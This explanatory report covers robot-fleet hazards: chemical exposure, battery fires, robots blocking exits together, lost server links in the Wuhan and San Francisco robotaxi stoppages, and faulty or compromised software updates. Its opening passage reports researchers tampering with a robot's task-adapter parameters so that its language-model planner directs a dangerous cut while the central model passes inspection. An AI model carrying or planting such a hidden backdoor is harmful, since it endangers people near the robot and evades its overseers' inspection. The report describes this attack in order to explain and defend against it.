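The language model that wrote the plans is of a kind that usually runs on a central server for many robots. The researchers left that model untouched and tampered only with a small set of parameters that adapts it to a robot's particular job, so an inspection of the central model would have found nothing wrong. Because the test used only one robot, it is evidence about a harmful plan and not about a fleet-wide attack, though other robots that used the same parameters would share the flaw. Finding, grabbing and cutting were all normal actions for this robot, and the plan was dangerous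 only because of what the robot was directed to cut.

### Sprays and ultraviolet light

A robot that sprays chemicals can hurt people it never touches. Indoors, the relevant measure is the occupational exposure limit, the highest airborne concentration that a regulator or expert body accepts for workers. It is usually an average over eight hours, often with a higher limit for 15 minutes. When a machine releases a substance at a steady rate, the concentration in a well-mixed room settles at that rate divided by the flow of fresh air. Halving the ventilation doubles the concentration, so the same disinfectant-spraying robot can be safe in one building and unsafe in another. If the server that controls the robots also runs the ventilation, one fault could increase the spraying and reduce the airflow at the same time.

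One person in a nearby vehicle can monitor several driverless orchard sprayers made by GUSS, an American company. The main protection is to keep people out of the orchard during spraying and for a set time afterwards. Mapped boundaries determine where such a machine opens its nozzles. This works if the map is right and the tank contains what the job specifies. If a boundary is in the wrong place, the machine could spray a footpath and record the job as normal.

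Some hospitals use mobile robots with ultraviolet lamps to disinfect empty rooms. The light can burn skin and eyes, and the harm depends on the dose, which is intensity multiplied by time. A widely used guideline for the common 254-nanometre lamps allows 6 millijoules per square centimetre in an eight-hour day. At an intensity of 1 milliwatt per square centimetre, a person would receive that dose in six seconds. These robots need an interlock, a switch or sensor that shuts off the lamp when someone enters. If the server starts a robot in an occupied room, an interlock wired to the lamp's power supply still protects people, but one that only reports to the software works only if the software responds by turning off the lamp.

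Robots without a sprayer can release chemicals by damaging what they handle. On 5 December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a single 9-ounce (255 g) can of bear repellent. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reported the township spokesman's account. The fumes stayed in one wing of one floor, but 24 people went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medical staff treated 30 more on site. Amazon expected everyone to be out of hospital within a day.

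The can contained concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers. According to *Nerelimomab Alleviates Capsaicin-Induced Acute Lung Injury by Inhibiting TNF Signaling and Apoptosis*, inhaling a little causes coughing and sneezing, but high concentrations can narrow the airways and injure the lungs, and several people have died.

Nothing in these accounts suggests a fault in central control. Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first* reported that Amazon declined to say how the can was damaged. Associated Press' *Federal agency probing accident that sickened Amazon workers* reported a federal investigation that could take six months. WIRED found two similar accidents. A robot ran over a can of the same kind of product at an Amazon site in Texas in 2015, and a worker said that a can burst in Indiana in 2018 because a person had dropped it. Since dropping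 a can has the same effect, the hazard comes mainly from the product and its packaging. A fleet manager could add to the hazard by, for example, sending robots through an aisle where cans had fallen.

### Batteries and heat

Almost every mobile robot has a battery that can start a fire, and its charger can start one too. Normally, circuits stop the charging when the voltage or temperature gets too high, with fire detectors and sprinklers as backup. The circuits protect against bad commands as long as their limits are fixed in the hardware. If the limits can be changed by an over-the-air update, one update can send a wrong limit to every battery in the fleet.

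On 5 February 2019, a robot caught fire while charging at the warehouse of the online grocer Ocado in Andover, England. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) reconstructs the night from camera footage. Electrical arcing started the fire at 1:41 am. The air-sampling smoke detection system did not respond, and an engineer noticed the flames at 2:15. Staff tried to put out the fire themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. The fire service received its first call about an hour after ignition.

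By then the fire was deep inside a storage grid 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, which Ocado had not designed for people to enter. Over four days, the crews tried every method they had. Nearby residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss. A second report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *PRESENTATION* (2019), says several hundred firefighters and support staff took part.

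Investigators found that the Andover fire began when a fault in a charging unit ignited one robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado told Logistics Manager that it had used this first-generation charger only at Andover, so the same defect could not occur at its other warehouses. The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reported that robots kept moving on the grid while crews worked among them, but neither of the fire service's reports mentions this. If the robots did keep moving, nobody had stopped the fleet, which would be a failure of central control as well as the electrical fault.

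Ocado had another fire on 16 July 2021, at its warehouse in Erith, London, after three robots collided. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reported that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. About 800 staff had left the building by the time they arrived, according to The Grocer. Nobody was hurt, and the site was operating again two days later. In its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado Group said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and attributed this to fire protection, much of it added after Andover.

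Central control is more likely to be involved in a collision than in a charger fault, because a central system plans the robots' routes on Ocado's grids. Either that system put robots in each other's way, or at least one robot failed to follow its route. Ocado did not say which in its statement. The fault affected three robots and did not spread through the fleet.

### Safe alone, dangerous together

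Engineers normally treat stopping as a robot's safe response to an obstacle, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit can block people's escape. The usual safeguard is a no-parking zone on the fleet manager's map, and some fleet managers also send robots to parking places when the fire alarm sounds. Both safeguards need a correct map and, in a fire, a server that can still reach the robots.

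One badly parked delivery cart rarely blocks a hospital corridor, but several can, even when each behaves correctly. Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide, beds are 1 metre wide and carts are 0.6 metres wide. One cart against the wall leaves 1.8 metres, and two side by side leave 1.2, so a bed can still pass. A third cart beside them leaves only 0.6 metres, which is too narrow for a bed. Each cart detected an obstacle and waited, and its scanner, bumper and speed limit all worked.

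Three carts waiting at the same lift can block the corridor without any shared fault. If 20 carts use the corridor and each independently spends 1% of its time waiting at that lift, three or more will be there together about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. An order that sends all 20 to the lift blocks the corridor as soon as the third one arrives, even though sending any one cart there is routine. The robotaxis that obstructed firefighters during the San Francisco blackout were likewise following a rule that is sensible for a single car.

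Other hazards add up in the same way. If one cleaning robot raises the disinfectant in a room's air to 40% of the exposure limit, three raise it to 120%. Twenty fully loaded Hercules robots carry more than 11 tonnes of stock. A warehouse floor may support that load when the robots are spread out but not when they gather in one bay. A charging room with enough ventilation for ten robots may overheat if fifty return at the same time.

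A safety test of one machine cannot reveal any of this, so someone has to set limits for the building, such as the number of robots allowed in each corridor or charging room. If the fleet manager enforces these limits, they are only as reliable as the server. Some physical measures don't depend on the server. A hospital can put parking bays away from the exits and buy carts with a brake release. A nurse can then push a cart of linen aside, though this would hardly work for a machine carrying half a tonne.

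## What happens when the server or the link stops answering

A robot can detect only that messages from its server have stopped arriving. This happens when the server crashes, but also when a steel shelf blocks the radio signal or the server has nothing to send. Engineers therefore make both sides send a *heartbeat*, a short message that goes out at fixed intervals even when there is no news. Each side also runs a timer that restarts whenever it receives a heartbeat. If the timer reaches a set limit, the *timeout*, that side treats the connection as lost and switches to the behaviour its designers chose for that case.

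In MQTT, the messaging protocol that VDA 5050 robots use, each robot sets a maximum interval between its messages when it connects to the broker. If one and a half intervals pass without a message, the broker closes the connection and can then alert the fleet manager. With a 20-second interval, the alert can come 30 seconds after the robot's last message.

A short timeout catches real failures sooner but also causes more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 robots should each receive a heartbeat every second, and the network loses 1% of messages at random. The probability of three losses in a row is one in a million, but with 86 million heartbeats due each day, a three-second timeout would produce about 86 false alarms daily. A five-second timeout would produce about one every four months, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres before reacting, instead of 4.5. Real networks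 produce more false alarms than this, because a robot behind a steel rack loses many messages in a row.

A steady heartbeat shows only that the link works and that the program sending the heartbeat is running. The program that plans the routes may still have frozen, or the remote staff may all be busy. A robot that asks for help therefore needs a second time limit, after which it stops waiting for an answer.

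### What a robot can do on its own

Once a robot has given up on the server, it has roughly four options.

| Response | What the robot needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | Everything for the job on board, including a current map | It misses new closures, warnings and stop orders |
| Finish the task, then wait | A complete order and a clear route | Many robots end up waiting at the same place |
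| Move out of the way, then stop | Working sensors and steering, and a free space | There is no space, or too many robots want it |
| Stop on the spot | Working brakes | The spot is a fast lane, a fire exit or a narrow street |

A robot vacuum that loses its connection can usually finish the room. A VDA 5050 robot drives on to its last released node and waits there, so it may finish only part of its task. Stopping on the spot suits a robot that can no longer rely on its sensors, because it requires the least of the machine. But a robotaxi that has lost only its link still has working cameras, steering and brakes, so it should be able to reach a better minimal-risk condition (the state a machine should enter when it cannot go on), such as being parked out of traffic.

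In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, several replied that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot reach those staff in time. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the clearest commitment. If a remote specialist does not respond to one of Aurora's driverless trucks for any reason, which would include a busy specialist as well as a broken link, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

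The companies were describing their own designs and provided no test results. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also identified a weakness in the plan, which assumes that the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it requested.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Its largest fleet is in Wuhan and has more than 1,000 cars, according to Tech Brew. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of those cars stopped in the road.

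Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and went to the scene with transport officials and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu did not say how many cars were in service that evening, so the fault may have hit most of the active fleet or only a small part of it.

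Some cars stopped in the fast lane of an expressway, with traffic passing on both sides. Online videos showed other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind, though police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

Wang interviewed one of these passengers, Lu Guanggu, for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered at customer service. After about 30 minutes, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a 20-minute journey took almost two hours. Baidu offered Lu two free rides and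 two 20-yuan vouchers.

Another passenger had an easier time, according to the Chinese newspaper Consumer Daily, citing Red Star News. The car turned a corner and stopped, and a message on the screen said to stay belted in and that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within seconds, offered a refund and said it was fine to get out. Other passengers told reporters that the button did nothing. The call centre, which the fleet also shares, may have had too many callers at once.

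### An unexplained failure

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. On 2 April a Wuhan transport official said an investigation was under way and the authorities would publish its findings. Consumer Daily reported that, as of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and were programmed to stop where they were. A July 2026 column on ifeng, a Chinese news site, presented this as fact but gave no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. The recorded message Lu heard fits this explanation, and a customer service agent told the other passenger the same thing.

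A cloud failure is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The screen in the other passenger's car showed a problem with the driving system, not the network. A faulty software update could have stopped many cars at once while every server was running, and customer service could have mistaken an expired certificate for a network fault.

If this explanation is right, the cars lost their connection and then stopped in traffic when they should have pulled over, as Zhu also argued. A backup server might have prevented the lost connection. Stopping in traffic was a design choice built into each car, and it would matter in a future outage from any cause. Lu's car did eventually move off the main carriageway, so at least one of the stopped cars could probably still drive.

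### China's pause on new permits

After the outage, regulators also restricted companies whose cars had not stopped. Regulators from three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety monitoring, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. China also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. The pause applied even to Pony AI and WeRide, two Baidu rivals that said their existing services were running normally.

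The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Bloomberg later reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually resuming permits (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

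In Wuhan, Baidu's Apollo Go service stayed suspended for about four months. Residents began seeing its cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could book rides in a few outlying districts, though some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August Apollo Go updated its user terms to list network failures, communication interruptions, hacking and power cuts among the risks passengers accept when they order a ride.

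A draft national standard completed in June would, according to ifeng, require a car to use its own onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

### San Francisco, where the answers came late

Waymo's cars also stopped in large numbers during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, but apparently for a different reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several specialists initially suspected the power cut had taken down the mobile network and cut the cars off from remote assistance. Waymo later told the state regulator that the backlog of requests had caused the delays, and did not mention a lost link. Poor mobile coverage may have added to the problem, but nearly all the long stops ended with the car driving on, so most of the cars cannot have been cut off permanently.

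Traffic lights began to fail around noon. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. City records show that when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, they had to move a Waymo car before more crews could get through. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

The worst delays to emergency crews came just as the remote assistance queue was growing. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the times. The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff first called the company's hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would arrive. At 5:32, the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told self-driving companies to keep their cars away, but a Waymo blocked the street. A dispatcher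 who phoned about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

A Waymo manager told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the company waited until about 5:55 pm to suspend service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. The company had also relied on the electricity supplier's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Most of the 42 robotaxi incidents that people reported to the city that day came in between 6 and 8 pm, though some of those cars may have stopped earlier. The city had received six reports the previous Saturday.

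The city's count is almost certainly too low, since its workers put emergencies ahead of filing reports. Seven of the 42 reports concerned robotaxis blocking buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes. The harm done by the cars is also hard to separate from that done by the blackout, which raised emergency calls by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%.

Waymo had some warning that its hotline could jam. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the December jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

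### How a queue runs away

Remote assistance works like a call centre, and it can fail suddenly when requests approach the limit of what staff can handle. Suppose 30 people take an average of 40 seconds per request, so together they can clear 45 a minute. If requests arrive at random at an average of 40 a minute, and handling times vary as queueing theory usually assumes, a car waits about 5 seconds for help. At 44 a minute, only 10% more, it waits about 52 seconds. Above 45 a minute, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

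If 90 requests arrive every minute and the staff can handle 45, the queue grows by 45 a minute and reaches 450 cars after ten minutes. A car that joins at that point waits ten minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 15 a minute and takes half an hour to clear, so a ten-minute surge causes 40 minutes of delays.

If the operator doubles the staff to 60 after ten minutes while 90 requests a minute are still coming in, the queue stops growing but stays at 450. Halving the number of requests from the start is more effective, for example by letting cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking. Waymo's later fleet-wide software change also aims to reduce requests. This example leaves out a limit on the length of a real queue. A waiting car does not normally send a second request, so Waymo's 829 cars in the blackout could hardly have had more than 829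 requests open at once.

Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, when its fleet was about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. If each request took 40 seconds, an invented figure, 70 agents could clear 105 a minute. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals between noon and 11 pm, or about 11 a minute. Even if they had asked for confirmation at every one, an even flow of requests would not have overwhelmed a team that size. Either the requests came in a sharp burst, as Waymo says, or each took much longer than 40 seconds, or a problem in handling the queue delayed the answers. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which.

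Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected that the cars' requests were handled poorly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wrote that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. In some images from San Francisco, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that has no room to move while the car in front of it is still in the queue. Someone has to decide which car should go first, and that is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate case.

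At the hearing, a city supervisor objected that some of the agents work in the Philippines. Distance probably had little to do with the delays. Waymo puts the median one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and an extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a car that has been waiting for minutes. The extra delay could matter more when an agent advises a car in moving traffic, because the agent sees the road slightly late.

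### A crowded pavement in Chicago

Robots can also get in each other's way while the server is working normally. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking the pavement. Their operator, Coco, told ABC7 that a deployment error had made several of them change route simultaneously as they left their station for the day (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

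The company apologised for the inconvenience but did not explain the error further, so it is unclear whether a person or a program made it. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone was hurt. A limit on how many robots may use one stretch of pavement might have caught the problem. A heartbeat would not have, since robots can stay in contact while they follow a bad plan.

### Warehouses and hospitals

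Public information about outages is harder to find for warehouses and hospitals than for streets, where passengers post videos and the police keep logs. The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* cannot show how often a whole site stops or what happens to people when it does.

VDA 5050 robots are designed to wait at released nodes, so the people who draw the map partly decide where robots will stand in an outage. They can avoid placing nodes in fire doorways and lift entrances, or have the fleet manager release a route through a narrow corridor only when the robot can drive to the far end. Neither measure helps if an obstacle or a fault stops the robot partway.

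A hospital also has to plan for lost deliveries, because its staff may depend on the carts for linen, meals or medicines. It needs people available to make the deliveries by hand when all the carts stop at once.

### Whether stopping is safe

A robot that has stopped can no longer run into anyone. A car that is unsure whether a junction is clear could kill someone by guessing wrong, while waiting two minutes usually only causes a delay. According to KQED, Waymo reports 88% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in San Francisco. Cautious rules probably contribute to this reported reduction, and an operator that relaxed them after every traffic jam might lose some of the benefit.

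Much of the argument for stopping, however, depends on other traffic being able to avoid the stopped car. A driver at 80 km/h needs roughly 70 metres to stop, about half for reacting and half for braking. On a bend where the driver can't see that far ahead, they may hit a stationary robotaxi without having done anything wrong. A passenger who stays in the robotaxi risks a collision from behind, and one who gets out has to walk across live traffic lanes. The same stop on a quiet side street would be almost harmless.

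Smith argues that the definition of a minimal-risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that stopping in an active lane does not automatically qualify. This affects how regulators classify the cars. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car is expected to reach a minimal-risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. If a car pauses in traffic in a way that a human driver would not while it waits for remote assistance, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, though companies that run cars with nobody at the wheel would find it hard to accept.

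Waiting for a person also makes sense only if the person's answer is likely to be better than the car's judgement, which it sometimes isn't. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. At a dark signal, the car already has a reasonable rule to follow, so a time limit on the wait looks better than an open-ended one. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, the car could cross as at any four-way stop if the way is clear, or turn off and park if it is not.

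Pulling over is the better default on most roads, but a large fleet may not find enough space. At 6 metres of kerb per car, 829 robotaxis would need about 5 kilometres of free parking, which few city centres have on a Saturday evening. Elevated roads may have no hard shoulder. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves, which requires a working link and someone to plan it.

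An operator therefore has to prepare for its whole fleet stopping, as well as a single car. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in exercises with the city. Smith and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, have called for plans that assume lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few recovery crews, which can all happen on the same day. Koopman suggested that Waymo stage mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

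## Faulty software updates and how releases are staged

A software update can also put the same new fault into every robot in a fleet, so the robots can fail together even while their server and network are working. Engineers try to catch such faults with a staged release, sending the update to a few robots first and to more only if those behave well.

### From source code to a running robot

An update begins as source code, which a build system on the maker's computers turns into a file the robot can run. That file can be faulty even if the new code is correct, for example because someone included an old version of one part. In December 2025 Intuitive Surgical, the American maker of the da Vinci surgical robots, recalled 47 displays made with outdated firmware (the software stored inside a device). A surgeon could lose depth perception, or the whole picture, while the instruments stayed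 active, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1355-2026* (2026), a copy of the official recall notice.

Engineers then test the file. *ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of tests for robots that use AI planners. The new version goes through an automatic check, then a shadow run, in which it processes recorded situations without controlling the robot, and finally a live trial. A shadow run can find a fault only if one of the recordings triggers it.

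Next, the maker signs the file with a secret key. The robot uses a matching public key to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that the software works, and it gives no protection if the robot doesn't check it. In June 2026 the British company CMR Surgical recalled two of its Versius surgical consoles because it had forgotten to enable Secure Boot, which checks the software's signature at start-up (US Food and Drug Administration, *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US*, 2026).

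A release server then offers the file to selected robots. A mistake in the selection can send the file to robots of the wrong model, or to the whole fleet instead of the intended test group.

The power or the connection may fail during installation. Robots with enough storage keep the old version in a second area until the new one has started, so that a failed installation doesn't leave them useless. *Roomba® 100 / 1000 Series Software Release Notes*, from the robot vacuum maker iRobot, lists 2025 fixes for updates that failed when the Wi-Fi dropped briefly and for robots that got stuck in update cycles. iRobot also fixed a bug that switched off the child lock whenever a robot restarted. Timing also matters, since a forklift should not restart while holding a pallet in the air.

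After the restart, the robot should test itself and report the result where someone will see it. After problems in 2022 with a screw in the da Vinci's instrument arms, Intuitive introduced a test to find bent ones. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), the test did not alert technicians to whether an arm had passed or failed, and arms that had failed stayed in clinical use. The recall began in November 2025 and covers 219 units.

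If the health check fails, the last step is a rollback, which restores the previous version.

### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025

Private cars have human drivers, but they receive software the same way robots do. On 10 October 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for the infotainment system of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Owners then described error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to Vercoe in *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*.

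The manufacturer, FCA US, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that the update could disrupt communication between the telematics box, which connects the car to outside networks, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset, and a moving car could lose drive power without warning. The two parts exchange data for features such as starting the car from a phone, according to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, and this connection allowed a fault in the communications software to affect the drive system.

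FCA received the first customer reports on the day of the update, but its safety office did not open an investigation until Tuesday 14 October. That day, the regulator phoned to tell the company about more than 200 complaints. FCA declared a safety defect two days later and recalled 24,238 vehicles in the United States. It expected to recall about 1,707 more in Canada. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

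FCA stopped further power losses by changing a policy on its servers while it worked on a permanent remedy. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US offered to notify them when the remedy was available. FCA did not say in its filing whether it had staged the release.

### Tesla's version 10.3, October 2021

Tesla reacted much faster in an older case. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, it released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver assistance system, to owners in an early-access programme. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

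The cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), was a break in communication between two onboard chips. The break occurred only when the car woke from either of two standby modes in which one chip was asleep. The software that interprets camera images then ran irregularly and could miscalculate other vehicles' speeds. A test in which the car never entered standby could not have found the fault.

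Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic braking, restored an older version, or did both. Engineers found the cause by that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 of 11,704 recalled cars had it. In an amended filing with NHTSA, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and reported that every car had the fix by 12 November. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

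Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that such problems were "to be expected with beta software", according to Claims Journal (2021). The early-access programme worked as a first stage because it kept the fault out of most Teslas. But it included nearly 12,000 cars on public roads, where a false emergency stop also endangers drivers behind who have not agreed to test the software.

### Records from hospitals, homes and warehouses

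Cars supply the best evidence because American law requires carmakers to report the cause of each safety defect, the number of vehicles affected and a chronology. *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), NHTSA's letter to FCA about the Jeep recall, also reminds the company that it must file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. Drivers can complain directly to the regulator, and the carmaker's records show which software version each car received.

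Hospital records are sparser and mostly concern surgical robots. Surgeons control these machines, so they are a fleet only in the sense that they share software. In November 2025 Intuitive recalled 12 da Vinci 5 consoles because a new software version could make information disappear from the monitors, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026* (2026). The FDA also lists a recall for MIRA, a miniature surgical robot, because one version of its software could cause a delay between the surgeon's hand controls and the robot's arms. Neither notice describes how the fault was missed in testing.

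Evidence on home robots comes largely from owners. In February 2021, some Roomba vacuums began spinning in circles and slamming into furniture after an automatic update, according to The Independent's *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*. The update affected the i7 and s9 models, and iRobot expected to release the fix over several weeks (SlashGear's *Roomba Robotic Vacuum Cleaner Software Fix Promised In The Coming Weeks*).

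Documented update failures in warehouses are very hard to find. Logistics Manager's report on the 2021 collision of three robots at Ocado's Erith warehouse, for example, did not mention an update. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that warehouse updates are safe, because a business that receives a bad one can settle the matter privately with its supplier.

### How much a test group can reveal

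*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda, describes update practice for robot fleets as fragmented and lists staged release with robust rollback as an open challenge. Part of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. Suppose a defect appears at random once in 2,000 robot-days, where one robot-day is one robot running for one day. The probability of seeing it at least once in *n* robot-days is

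P = 1 − e^(−*n*/2,000)

For 100 robots running for one day, P is about 5%. To reach 95%, the operator needs about 6,000 robot-days, which would keep those 100 robots busy for two months. Widening the test group saves time. With a fleet of 10,000, the operator might proceed like this:

| Stage | Robots | Days | Total robot-days so far | Chance that the defect has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 10% |
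| 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,200 | 80% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 | 6,200 | 95% |

The rest of the fleet gets the update after six days. Even if nothing goes wrong in the early stages, that is only weak evidence that the update has no rare defects. After 100 robot-days without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 33 robot-days (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 failures a day across the fleet.

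For a rare, random defect, staging mainly limits how many more failures occur between the first one and the order to stop. On average, the first failure comes after 2,000 robot-days at any pace of release. If engineers take a day to react, 10,000 robots will have about five more failures in that time, while 1,000 robots will have at most about a 50% chance of another. Staging helps far more when a defect disables every robot that installs the update, because a first stage of 100 limits the loss to 100 robots instead of 10,000.

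The two car recalls give a rough idea of real defect rates. Jeep received more than 200 complaints from 24,238 cars in about four days, or one for every 120 cars. At that rate, a first group of 400 cars would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one complaint in the same period. Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 cars, or one for every 300, so it would have needed a first group of about 1,000 cars for the same chance. Smaller groups might have been enough, since many drivers who notice a fault never report it and Tesla switched off the faulty functions within hours.

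These figures hold only if somebody recognises that the update caused the first failure. If robots already stop for unexplained reasons once in 20 robot-days, the operator should expect 300 such stops in 6,000 robot-days, give or take about 17. Three extra stops would be too few to notice against that variation. A new kind of failure, such as a robot driving in circles, is much easier to spot than a small rise in an existing kind.

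### What a test group misses

The formula also assumes that each day of testing is like any other. A test that ends in February will not reveal a failure caused by a certificate that expires on 1 March, however many robots take part. When the certificate expires, every robot that relies on it can fail on the same day. Engineers can find such defects by setting test robots' clocks forward, but only if they choose a date that triggers the failure.

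The first stage of a release should include a few robots from every climate, building type and hardware version, even if it would be easier to use the ones nearest the engineers. In May 2025 iRobot fixed a time-zone bug that had made some scheduled cleaning start at unexpected times. A test group in a single city could miss a bug like that, just as tests in a dry summer would miss problems caused by snow.

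Some defects appear only when many robots do the same thing at once. If every robot downloads a new map at midnight, a server may handle 100 downloads but fail under 10,000. A similar weakness caused the backlog of requests to Waymo's remote assistance staff during the San Francisco blackout. A trial with a small group of robots would not have overwhelmed the staff, so finding the problem would have required simulating the whole fleet.

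Staging also leaves a fleet running two software versions for a while, which can be a problem if an assessor has certified only one of them. The usual tools identify a system by a digital fingerprint of its software, which changes with every trial. Qin and colleagues argue that the safest practice would then be to recertify the robot each time. They propose a fingerprint that covers the names of the robot's abilities, such as grasping and placing, but not their versions. This fingerprint stayed the same in 100 trial releases on a simulated robot arm. That solves the record-keeping problem, but a new version of "grasp" that squeezes three times as hard would have the same fingerprint as the old one. An assessor would still have to decide which changes the certificate can cover.

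### Limiting the damage from a stolen signing key

Staging offers no protection against an intruder who can sign software, because the intruder has no reason to start with a small group. If a single key signs everything, whoever steals it can make the whole fleet accept harmful software. The Update Framework (TUF), a public design for software repositories, divides this power among four roles with separate keys:

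- The root role certifies the keys of all the roles and can replace them.
- The targets role signs a fingerprint of each genuine file.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the versions that belong together.
- The timestamp role confirms that this list is current.

An early specification of TUF advises operators to store the root key offline and to ensure that "no single point of failure" gives access to both the target and release keys. The most powerful roles can also require several signatures. In an example from Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, eight administrators each hold a root key and at least five must sign. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of five or more being stolen that year would be about 1 in 180 million. But if all eight administrators keep their keys in the same office, one burglary could be enough, so they need to store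 their keys in different places.

*zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes Uptane as the current industry standard for over-the-air car updates. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that Uptane's main addition to TUF is a second server, the director repository, which works out the right software for each vehicle. The director has to respond to vehicles automatically, so most of its keys are online, where an intruder can reach them more easily. The image repository holds the software files, which people sign with offline keys. A computer with full verification installs a file only if the signed information from both servers matches. An intruder who controls the director can therefore choose among genuine files but cannot add a new one. That choice can still cause harm, because two genuine versions may not work together.

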